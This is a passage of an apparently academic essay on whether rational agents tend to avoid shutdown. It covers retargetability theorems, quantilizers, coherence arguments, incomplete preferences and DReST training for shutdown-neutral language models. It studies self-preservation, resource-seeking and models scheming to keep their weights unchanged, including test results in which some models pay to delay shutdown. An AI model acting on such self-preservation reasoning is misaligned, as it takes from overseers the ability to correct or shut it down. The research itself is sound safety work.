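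The theorem doesn't apply to every procedure or every set of options. An agent that always chooses Off isn't retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't change what it does. The options available through On must also include copies of those available through Off, and it isn't enough for On to offer more options. Suppose Off still leads to A, but On leads to a choice between two gambles: a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, or the reverse. Neither gamble is a copy of Off's option, because relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser that values A at 10 can get at most 6.3 from On, and one that values A at 9 can get at most 7. A maximiser therefore chooses Off in 4 of the 6 rankings, even though On offers more options.

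### Choosing outcomes or choosing steps

The agents that choose On 75% of the time select an outcome and then take whatever steps lead to it. An agent that tosses a coin between the two first steps, Off and On, chooses On only 50% of the time. It ignores the outcomes' values, but so does an agent that selects among the four outcomes at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference between these two agents to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. The driver needs to know the way, so a world model and some ability to plan still matter when the choice of outcome is random.

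The same applies to noise. Suppose the noisy agent from before applies its noise when choosing the first step instead of the outcome. It values Off at the utility of A and On at the utility of its favourite among B, C and D, which it expects to get later. With the same utilities and temperature, it chooses On in about 71% of cases. As the noise increases, this share falls towards 50%, while the agent that applies its noise to outcomes stays at 75%.

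A satisficer can also search its options in some order and stop at the first acceptable one. If it accepts its top two outcomes and checks Off first, it stops there whenever A is in its top two. That happens in 12 of the 24 rankings, so it chooses On in the other 50%. If it accepts its top three outcomes instead, it chooses On in 25% of rankings. If it checks On first, it always chooses On, because at least one of B, C and D is always in its top two. The theorem doesn't apply when the agent checks Off first, because swapping A with another acceptable outcome leaves A acceptable. A designer who wanted a machine to accept shutdown might therefore have more success making it consider shutdown first than only lowering its standards.

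Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to explore the difference between rewarding actions and rewarding outcomes. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If we attach rewards directly to these actions, an agent that maximises reward will pick something other than down for about four in five ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose every action except down is fatal. The agent rewarded for actions will usually get itself killed, whereas an agent rewarded for later outcomes will usually go down, because a dead player can reach few of those outcomes.

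An agent that maximises a reward attached to the final screen will leave the first room within 1,000 steps for the great majority of reward functions. Far more final screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because there are more places to be and more combinations of items to hold.

A learning algorithm may not be good enough to find the best option. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards in a video game that give a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room for any of these rewards, so swapping the items' values can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword. If its rewards lead it to stay in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword sends it out for the sword. Go-Explore,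 a later algorithm that explores much more of the game, is even easier to redirect this way.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can learn whatever task its users choose. On this view, the rewards of agents in 2022 did give them a reason to resist shutdown, but the agents couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. The speculation is plausible for algorithms that learn from scratch, but it is an informal extension of the theorem. Knowing that a system can be trained for many goals also isn't enough to predict which goal a particular training run will produce.

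### Quantilizers

The usual hope behind satisficing is that an agent that doesn't optimise very hard will be less likely to do anything extreme. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q gets smaller it behaves more like a maximiser.

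Suppose the base distribution in the four-outcome example gives A 70% probability and the other outcomes 10% each, perhaps because the people it is based on usually let the machine be switched off. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes outcomes from the top of its ranking until it has half the probability, then samples from that half. If it ranks A second, the half consists of 10 percentage points for the top-ranked outcome and 40 for A, so it chooses On with a probability of 10/50, or 20%. The table gives the probability of choosing On for each rank of A and several values of q.

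| q | A ranked first | A ranked second | A ranked third | A ranked last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 14% | 29% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A little selection lowers the average because it cuts off unlikely outcomes at the bottom of the ranking more easily than it cuts off A. Stronger selection raises it, and at q = 0.1 the quantilizer always picks its favourite outcome and matches the maximiser's 75%. If the base distribution gave each outcome 25%, the average would be 75% for any q, because the rule would depend only on the ranking. Turner and Tadepalli's proof for quantilizers covers only uniform base distributions like this one.

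Taylor proved a bound on costs that the utility function leaves out. According to MIRI, the expected cost of using a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The bound holds for costs that are never negative, because sampling from the best fraction q multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. In the table, the base distribution gives On a probability of 30%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double that, and it does so when A comes last. With q = 0.1 the limit is 300%, which rules out nothing. But if the base distribution gave On a probability of only 0.01%, the same quantilizer would choose it at most 0.1% of the time, whatever its utility function.

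According to MIRI, quantilizers also have an advantage over ordinary satisficers, which might build a maximiser because that could be a very effective way to get an acceptable result. A quantilizer would be unlikely to build one if its base distribution made doing so very improbable. The same reasoning applies to seizing resources.

A quantilizer's safety depends heavily on choosing the base distribution well and on not using the quantilizer too often. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, possibly because the limit on probabilities applies to each decision and the increases multiply. If each decision can make a bad action 10 times as likely, three decisions can make a bad sequence 1,000 times as likely. Turner has also argued that people will probably rerun a quantilizer until it produces something interesting, so its safety in practice depends on how safe the base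 distribution is among interesting plans. In the example, if the operators threw away every run that ended in Off, they would keep only runs in which the machine chose On. It's also unclear how to build a quantilizer with current methods. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train one is an open problem.

The case for mild optimisation therefore depends on what the agent does instead of maximising. If a satisficer wants at least 100 paperclips and picks at random among all the plans that would make at least that many, it may well pick one that makes billions. It probably won't if it tries familiar plans first or samples from what people would do. Turner similarly argues that we can't redirect a system trained to imitate people by swapping the utilities of outcomes, because it copies behaviour without using those utilities.

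### Goals learned in training

Training narrows the goals an agent might have, so they aren't a random draw from all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how much of the result still holds after this narrowing. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour there. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

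Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that none of the states it can reach from this situation, including the shutdown state, appeared in training. The rewards of these states don't affect how the agent should have behaved in training, so we can rearrange them among the states without leaving the training-compatible set.

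The earlier swapping argument then applies to any state the agent can keep returning to, because the agent can collect that state's reward many times but the shutdown reward only once. If there are n suitable states of this kind, the theorem implies that, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, this minimum is 75%, as in the four-outcome example.

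A suitable state must be worth returning to even though the agent values later rewards less. Suppose the agent can visit a state only every tenth step, starting at the tenth. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, all those visits together are worth about 0.6 of an immediate one, so the proof doesn't apply to that state. If the factor is 0.95, they are worth about 1.6, and the proof applies. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, because an agent that lost something at every step might prefer shutdown to end the losses.

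Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that these are simplifying assumptions, as are the finite environment and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. The most doubtful one is that training selects a goal from the compatible set at random. In the CoinRun example, both goals value new levels according to features the agent has already met, such as coins and the ends of levels. If learned goals generally work like this, the rewards of unfamiliar states depend partly on their resemblance to familiar ones, so we can't swap those rewards freely. The result still shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with avoiding shutdown later, but the figure of n/(n + 1) depends on the random draw.

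### What an average over goals leaves out

These results all describe what a procedure does across many goals, so Thorstad's objection about motivational inertness applies to them too. For one system that already has a goal, the choice rule can matter a lot. A maximiser that ranks shutdown first always shuts down. A satisficer with the same ranking that picks at random from its top two outcomes stays on half the time.

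The rule also matters for a population if some goals are more common than others. The table compares the original population, in which all 24 rankings are equally likely, with the earlier one in which training has led half the agents to rank A first and the rest are spread evenly over the other 18 rankings. The noisy agent has the same utilities and temperature as before.

| Rule | On, all rankings equally likely | On, half rank A first |
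|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 75% | 50% |
| Noisy choice of outcome | 75% | 62% |
| Pick at random from the top two | 75% | 67% |
| Pick the worst outcome | 75% | 83% |
| Accept the top two, check Off first | 50% | 33% |
| Toss a coin between first steps | 50% | 50% |

When we assumed nothing about the agents' goals, picking the best outcome and picking at random from the top two gave the same result. Once training has made shutdown (A) a common favourite, picking at random from the top two leaves more agents running than picking the best. An agent that chooses with some randomness or settles for a good enough option follows its goals less closely, which is a disadvantage if the goals are good.

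Turner and Tadepalli themselves write that their results give no cause for concern if a system shares human interests or its decisions aren't retargetable.

Turner has since become more critical of the theorems. One of his reservations, already in a footnote to the 2022 paper, is that reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a network, but the resulting network may not be trying to get reward. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function therefore doesn't automatically apply to networks trained with that function. He later wrote that his first paper on power-seeking made this mistake very strongly and the second less so, and that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems.

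Turner has also argued that even if most goals that fit the training have a certain property, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce a goal with that property. He gives the example of a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that answers those 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong. If training picked at random from the functions that fit, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but networks trained this way learn to add. Turner was criticizing a different counting argument, about AI systems that deceive their developers, but in the same essay he described his own two papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

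This is a strong objection to using n/(n + 1) as a forecast. But it doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown, because training could also make goals that require staying on more common than they would be in a random draw. Turner said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy. He still thinks the theorems are informative about decision-makers that care about things in the world, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. In a later comment, he wrote that the theorems concern systems that use an internal utility function to compare their own plans, not the best policies for a reward function.

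## Agents whose preferences are incomplete or inconsistent

The noisy agents and satisficers of the last section all had a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes, though some used it poorly. It isn't clear that people have such a ranking. How close trained networks come to having one is also an open question, though researchers have begun to measure this in language models.

The usual means are often just as useful to an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Omohundro's traveller drives in circles between three cities, and no utility function over cities fits her preferences. She still needs petrol for every leg, and more of it than someone who can settle in one place. In the four-outcome example, an agent with circular preferences among B, C and D still chooses On if it prefers all three to A.

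Gaps in an agent's ranking can matter more, because an agent that doesn't rank being on against being off may have no reason to stay on. It is therefore important whether a capable agent could keep such a gap, and a well-known argument implies that it couldn't.

### The coherence argument

Omohundro's claim that machines will repair their own vulnerabilities is an early version of the coherence argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a fuller version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), which also uses circular preferences among cities. Any consistent ranking of the cities would avoid the wasted trips, so the argument doesn't determine which city an agent should like best. Yudkowsky calls the argument one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to the same few properties.

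The argument's first premise is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. It follows that we can represent such agents as expected utility maximisers.

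The first premise is supposed to rest on mathematics. Von Neumann and his co-author Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent's ranking of lotteries has no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
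- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that people usually cite and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and two similar ones, Savage's and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem, don't mention losses or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

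So each of the four conditions needs its own argument that breaking it leads to a loss. Such an argument is fairly easy to give for circular preferences. A critic commenting on Thornley's post imagined an agent that names the price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, and proved that if no round trip costs it money overall, its preferences contain no circles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circles isn't enough to give an agent a utility function. The critic acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

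Completeness matters for the other conditions too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for each of the four in a 2022 book, and Thornley notes that the arguments for the last three all assume completeness.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, even though it knows in advance which trades it will be offered. We can build one for the chess program from the first section, which prefers eleven scrappy wins to ten but can't rank either against four beautiful ones.

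Suppose the program is on course for eleven scrappy wins. Someone offers it four beautiful wins in exchange, and since it doesn't prefer the scrappy ones, it may accept. Then someone offers ten scrappy wins for the four beautiful ones, and it may accept again. It now has ten scrappy wins, but would have had eleven if it had refused both trades.

A program that considered four beautiful wins and eleven scrappy ones equally good would be safe from this, because it would prefer the beautiful wins to ten scrappy ones and refuse the second trade. This is also why we can't represent a gap in preferences by giving both options the same utility. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom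 would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other.

Thornley replies that nothing forces the program through the pump, because at each step it can refuse without acting against any preference. He suggests that agents with gaps in their preferences could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The program could then swap eleven scrappy wins for four beautiful ones, but it couldn't go on to swap those four for anything worse than the original eleven.

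The policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can look ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have kept X. An agent that can't foresee its later choices may still end up worse off, but Thornley attributes that to its ignorance rather than to the gaps in its preferences.

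This seems enough to defeat the pump as an argument that capable agents must have complete preferences.

### Whether the gaps would last

Defenders of the coherence argument can reasonably reply that the policy may work by making the agent act as if its preferences had no gaps. Once the program has given up eleven scrappy wins for four beautiful ones, it has to refuse to trade those four for ten scrappy wins, just as it would if it preferred the beautiful ones. After enough choices, it might behave like an ordinary utility maximiser.

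Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this worry trammelling and tries to limit it. He adapts Richard Bradley's rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), to series of choices. The agent compares whole plans, and among those it finds acceptable now, it picks any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that looks ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results.

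He argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent foresees all its choices. The program that knows about both trades can plan to end with either eleven scrappy wins or four beautiful ones, and if it plans for the four, refusing the second trade is part of that plan. He compares the program to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off the other way.

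If the second trade comes as a surprise, a gap in the program's preferences can close, because the program has to keep the beautiful wins rather than take ten scrappy ones, even though it doesn't rank the scrappy ones lower. But Petersen proves that if options fall into groups, and the agent can compare them within a group but not across groups, then at least one option from each group stays open to free choice, however many surprises the agent meets.

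Wentworth objected that what matters for shutdown is how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan. An agent might freely choose between a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button and one in which nobody does, then stop its operators from changing the result. Petersen agreed that a free choice at the start isn't enough. He said that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to prevent this behaviour, and that he hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent with all the parts would act.

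Wentworth also pictures an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one member of the chess program's committee cares about wins and another about beautiful moves. One offer gains five wins but loses one beautiful move, and a second gains five beautiful moves but loses one win. One of the members would veto either offer alone, but the two together gain four wins and four beautiful moves. An agent that expects both offers should commit to accepting both, and anyone watching would think it was willing to trade wins against beauty.

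This shows that a competent agent won't treat every small choice separately. But the program could still have no preference between a whole plan with three more wins and one with three more beautiful moves. Defenders can also reply that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there is a similarly capable one without them, which is often simpler. That may be true, but which of the two we get depends on training, and we can't predict the result of training from a money pump argument.

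### How strong the pressure is

The coherence argument also assumes that avoiding sure losses is worth the effort. The philosopher Adam Bales questions this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). On completeness he is closer to the defenders than to Thornley, and suspects that the money pump succeeds if we only want to model how a machine behaves. He thinks the argument is weakest on continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and still pay a penny when the chance is 1%, 0.1% or smaller. Paying this way looks odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

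His broader objection is that successful organisations tolerate inconsistency. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they vote by majority, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's preferences may be consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards vote by majority, so the inconsistency presumably does little harm, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

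Like Bostrom, Bales notes that inconsistency does little harm if nobody is there to exploit it. He adds that a would-be exploiter could often lie or make threats instead, which works on a perfect utility maximiser too. Consistency also has drawbacks. The effort of making a machine consistent could have gone into improving it in other ways, and calculating expected utilities over finely described outcomes quickly becomes intractable. A machine with circular preferences may not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might use resources to get something the original machine considers worse.

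Bales concludes that we should expect some pressure towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that a machine often meets or where people could take advantage of it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends a similarly modest version of the argument. This version seems right, but the pressure is much stronger against circular preferences than against incomplete ones, because an agent with circular preferences can lose something each time it goes round the circle, while an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by following Thornley's policy.

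### Every behaviour maximises something

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, we might learn very little from it. Bales takes up AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's 2018 point that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. We can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent acts exactly as it actually does, and 0 to all the others.

Knowing that a utility function fits an agent doesn't tell us whether the agent will stay on, gather resources or do anything else. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it could also value a banana most at the first step, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time. Likewise, an agent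 that always chooses Off in the four-outcome example maximises a function that assigns 1 to choosing Off.

The coherence argument therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes can include every detail of a history, no behaviour violates the four conditions. If they can't, the conditions rule out some behaviour, but we need a separate reason to think that the agent cares only about outcomes of the permitted kind. Bales suggests that current training methods, or a tendency for successful agents to have simple goals, might provide one. An agent whose utility function gives one point for each game of chess won, at any time and in any place, would have a use for survival and resources. The prediction that it will seek them depends on the content of that function.

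The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out a problem with appealing to simple utility functions. Suppose a machine acts at random 10% of the time. Its program can be very short, but over 1,000 steps the machine takes about 100 random actions, and a utility function that makes the whole sequence optimal has to accommodate each of them. The longer the machine runs, the more complicated the function gets, though the machine stays just as simple. So even if most simple utility functions favoured staying on, it wouldn't follow that most simple machines do.

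The natural reply, which Ngo anticipated, is to describe the machine as maximising a simple function with some noise, like the Boltzmann-rational agents discussed earlier. This description is sensible, but it adds a claim about how the machine chooses, and the coherence argument contains no such claim.

### Gaps in the four-outcome example

An agent can have many gaps in its preferences and still tend to stay on. Suppose it can compare A with each of B, C and D, but can't rank any two outcomes that are both better than A or both worse. If we start from the 24 equally likely rankings and remove the comparisons the agent can't make, A still beats everything else in 6 cases. In the other 18, at least one outcome available from On is better than A, so the agent chooses On in 75% of cases, the same share as for the maximiser.

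Now suppose the agent can rank B, C and D but can't compare any of them with A. It no longer has a reason to choose On, but it has no reason to choose Off either. If it tosses a coin, it chooses On 50% of the time, and it could choose On every time without acting against its preferences.

The difference is clearest when the agent must give something up to stay on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will shut the agent down, and it can raise its chance of staying on to 90% by using resources that it would otherwise use later. A maximiser that values A, the outcome of shutdown, at 0 and its favourite outcome at 3 has an expected utility of 1.5 if it does nothing. If using the resources now lowers the value of its favourite outcome to 2.5, its expected utility still rises to 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so it will use them.

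For the agent with the gap, paying makes things worse if it stays on and no better if it doesn't, so it has no reason to pay. We need a further condition to be sure that it will refuse, because an agent with gaps might also have no preference between the two gambles as a whole.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposal for machines that accept shutdown leaves a gap in the agent's preferences here and adds such a condition. In 2024, he had shown why it is difficult to get more ordinary agents to accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions, which include having transitive preferences, looking ahead, and caring about tampering with the button only for its results. Under these assumptions, an agent acts on its preferences between the resulting lotteries, and many agents plausibly think they can do more good by staying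 on.

Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent can prefer writing a good report to writing a bad one if it is shut down at noon either way, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight. As with the pizzas, this lack of preference can't be indifference, so an expected utility maximiser with useful preferences between trajectories of the same length can't meet the condition.

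He proves that this, together with other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality. Roughly, the agent never gives something up to make one length more likely than another. More exactly, suppose two options leave the same lengths possible. If one is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the agent picks that one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. In the four-outcome example, with Off and On as the two lengths, the agent refuses to pay for the 90% chance.

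A neutral agent loses this reason to resist shutdown because extra time no longer counts in favour of an option. It can still have a reason to gather resources. If more computing power would improve its work whether shutdown comes at noon or midnight, the agent takes it, even if this makes early shutdown less likely, because it ignores that effect. It may also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals while it runs, if the change would make its work worse by its current standards. The proposal targets one convergent goal, so developers would need something else to deal with the others.

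### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward scheme for producing such agents, called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row. Each time, its reward depends on how well it did compared with the best possible result for the trajectory length it chose, and the reward shrinks if it has already chosen that length often in the series. Since each run looks the same to the agent, it can't take turns between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as it can for that length.

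They first tried this in small gridworlds with simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. In their gridworlds, the agent moves between cells to collect coins of different values, and it can lengthen the episode by entering a cell with a button that delays shutdown. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is how randomly the agent chooses between episode lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

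After 100 million steps of training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.00 on neutrality in gridworlds they hadn't seen, under both learning algorithms. Agents with the DReST reward scored 0.75 and 0.77. Surprisingly, the DReST agents were also more useful in these gridworlds, scoring 0.74 under both algorithms compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better in the training gridworlds, so their disadvantage was in generalizing to new ones.

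For language models, Cullen and colleagues wrote 2,048 prompts about tasks such as analysing a dataset. In one, the model can stop after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 timesteps with one that scores 9 or 7. The aim is for it to pick at random between the 5 and the 9, and never to pick the 3 or the 7. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results, and reran the experiments with larger models and the options in random order. *Towards shutdownable agents*, as updated in October 2026, gives these neutrality scores on 500 new prompts:

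| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Usefulness was at least 0.99 in every case, but this measure doesn't count the score a model loses by being neutral. In the dataset example, a model that always chose the longer time would average 9, while one that split its choices evenly would average 7 and still get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because a model that maximised its raw score would have to prefer the longer time, and could then have a reason to resist shutdown. They hope neutral agents would lose less in deployment, where agents usually can't choose how long they run without giving something up.

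A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time to make a later shutdown more likely, a choice they hadn't faced in training. In one prompt, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 timesteps, when its brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of lasting until 110,000, when it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but its brief would then score only 1 or 7. A maximiser writes the script because it raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, while a neutral agent doesn't, because the brief would be two points worse whenever shutdown came.

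Compared with ordinary training, DReST lowered the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. In a second test, where the expected gain from paying was small, the share fell by 17 to 27 points. A fully neutral model would refuse to pay in both tests. If models with ordinary training pay at least as often when the gain is larger, as one would expect, then at least one of the DReST models must still have paid in a fair number of cases. The models were also answering written questions that spelled out the costs and probabilities, which is easier than recognising in the middle of a long task that a useful step also postpones shutdown.

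## Whether the agent cares about later outcomes

An agent can have complete and consistent preferences, always pick the best option, and still have no reason to stay on. Whether it has one depends on what its preferences are about. The agents in the theorems value the states they reach or the outcomes they end up with. An agent could instead value the whole sequence of things it sees, or its own actions, or only what happens in the next few seconds.

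### States, histories and actions

Turner compared some of these possibilities after realising that his power-seeking theorems hold for any agent that picks the best of a finite set of lotteries, not only for agents in Markov decision processes. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips a particular pixel on the first step, it "dies", and none of its later actions affect the image.

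Suppose the agent's utility function assigns a number to each observation history, the full sequence of images the agent sees. Dying leads to only one history. With only four pixels to choose from, an agent that survives has 49 choices left, which lead to 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If each history is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it almost certainly has to survive to get its favourite.

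The same effect appears with smaller numbers if we extend the four-outcome example. At each of k later steps, an agent that chooses On presses one of three buttons to pick screen B, C or D. An agent that chooses Off sees a blank screen, A, for all k steps. As in Turner's example, it can still press the buttons, but they do nothing. The table gives the share of agents that choose On if every available result is equally likely to be an agent's favourite.

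| What the agent values | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The sequence of screens | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An agent that values only the final screen has four possible results however long it runs, so the share stays at 75%. An agent that gets a reward for each state and cares about its average reward is in roughly the same situation, and Turner describes its tendency to survive as moderate. The tendency is much stronger in agents that value whole sequences, because each extra step triples the number of sequences available from On and adds none from Off. Turner suggests that a powerful system with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function.

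If the agent also values which buttons it presses, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. It can press the buttons in just as many orders when it is off, so staying on offers no more possible results. Turner expects the best behaviour for a random utility function of this kind to look like random twitching. His argument covers only environments without chance, but he doubts that adding chance would produce any interesting convergence.

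An agent isn't safe just because its utility function could take its own actions into account. Shah's point about histories implies that such functions can fit any behaviour, including that of a chess program that ignores its own key presses and counts only wins. The many actions a machine can take while it is off all have the same result, and this gives the agent a reason to avoid being off only if it cares about results.

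### Discounting

An agent can also care about results but give less weight to later ones. Suppose we assign utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to A, B, C and D at random. Off pays immediately and On pays one step later, and the agent multiplies a payoff by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. It therefore chooses On if

γ × (the highest of B, C and D) > A

If A is worth 3, the best alternative is worth at most 2, so the agent chooses Off. If A is worth 2, On is worth 3γ, and the agent chooses it only if γ is above 2/3. If A is worth 1, γ must be above 1/3, and if A is worth 0, any γ above 0 is enough. These four cases are equally likely, which gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column assumes that an agent that stays on gets its favourite outcome at every later step instead of once, which multiplies the value of On by 1/(1 − γ).

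| γ | On pays once | On pays at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% |

So a fairly impatient agent may still tend to stay on if staying on keeps bringing rewards. The timing of A matters too. If A also arrived one step later, γ would discount both options equally, and the share would return to 75% for any γ above 0. The middle column also assumes that the outcomes are good, so the agent wants them soon. With utilities of −3, −2, −1 and 0, the share is 75% for any γ above 0, because the best outcome is worth 0 whenever it arrives.

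An agent that doesn't care about outcomes might just rank its two possible first actions, Off and On. If both rankings are equally likely, it chooses On 50% of the time.

Computer chess shows how looking further ahead changes behaviour. Beal and Smith studied programs that assign random values to positions, so the values have nothing to do with winning. Such a program plays random moves if it looks only one move ahead, but programs that look further ahead consistently beat those that don't. The highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so a program that takes its own later moves into account favours positions that will leave it with many moves. Having many moves is usually an advantage in chess, whatever you plan to do with them.

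### Caring about other things too

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is clearer to ask what machines will care about than whether they will resemble expected utility maximisers. In his terms, acting somewhat like a maximiser means caring about the future, and acting exactly like one means caring only about the distant future. He applies this to language models that scheme to prevent changes to their weights. Training gives a model a preference for being helpful, harmless and honest, and implicitly a preference for staying that way. Because the second preference concerns the future, he expects instrumental convergence to follow unless the model's other concerns override it.

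To add such a concern to the four-outcome example, suppose the agent has the same utilities as before and doesn't discount, but dislikes resisting shutdown, so choosing On lowers its utility by c. If c is below 1, 75% of agents still choose On, because every agent that would otherwise prefer On gains at least 1 from it. The share is 50% if c is between 1 and 2, 25% if it is between 2 and 3, and zero if it is above 3. A weak concern for the future can therefore make an agent stay on, but only if its competing concerns are weaker.

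Tarsney makes a similar point about his strongest results, in which a random agent is certain to choose the more powerful situation. He says an aversion to seeking power would remove the certainty, but perhaps not the tendency to choose it. In the example, the tendency survives an aversion of 0.5 and disappears with an aversion of 1.5. The aversion needed to remove the tendency depends on how much the agent stands to gain, so one that is strong enough in everyday situations could be too weak when the stakes are unusually high.

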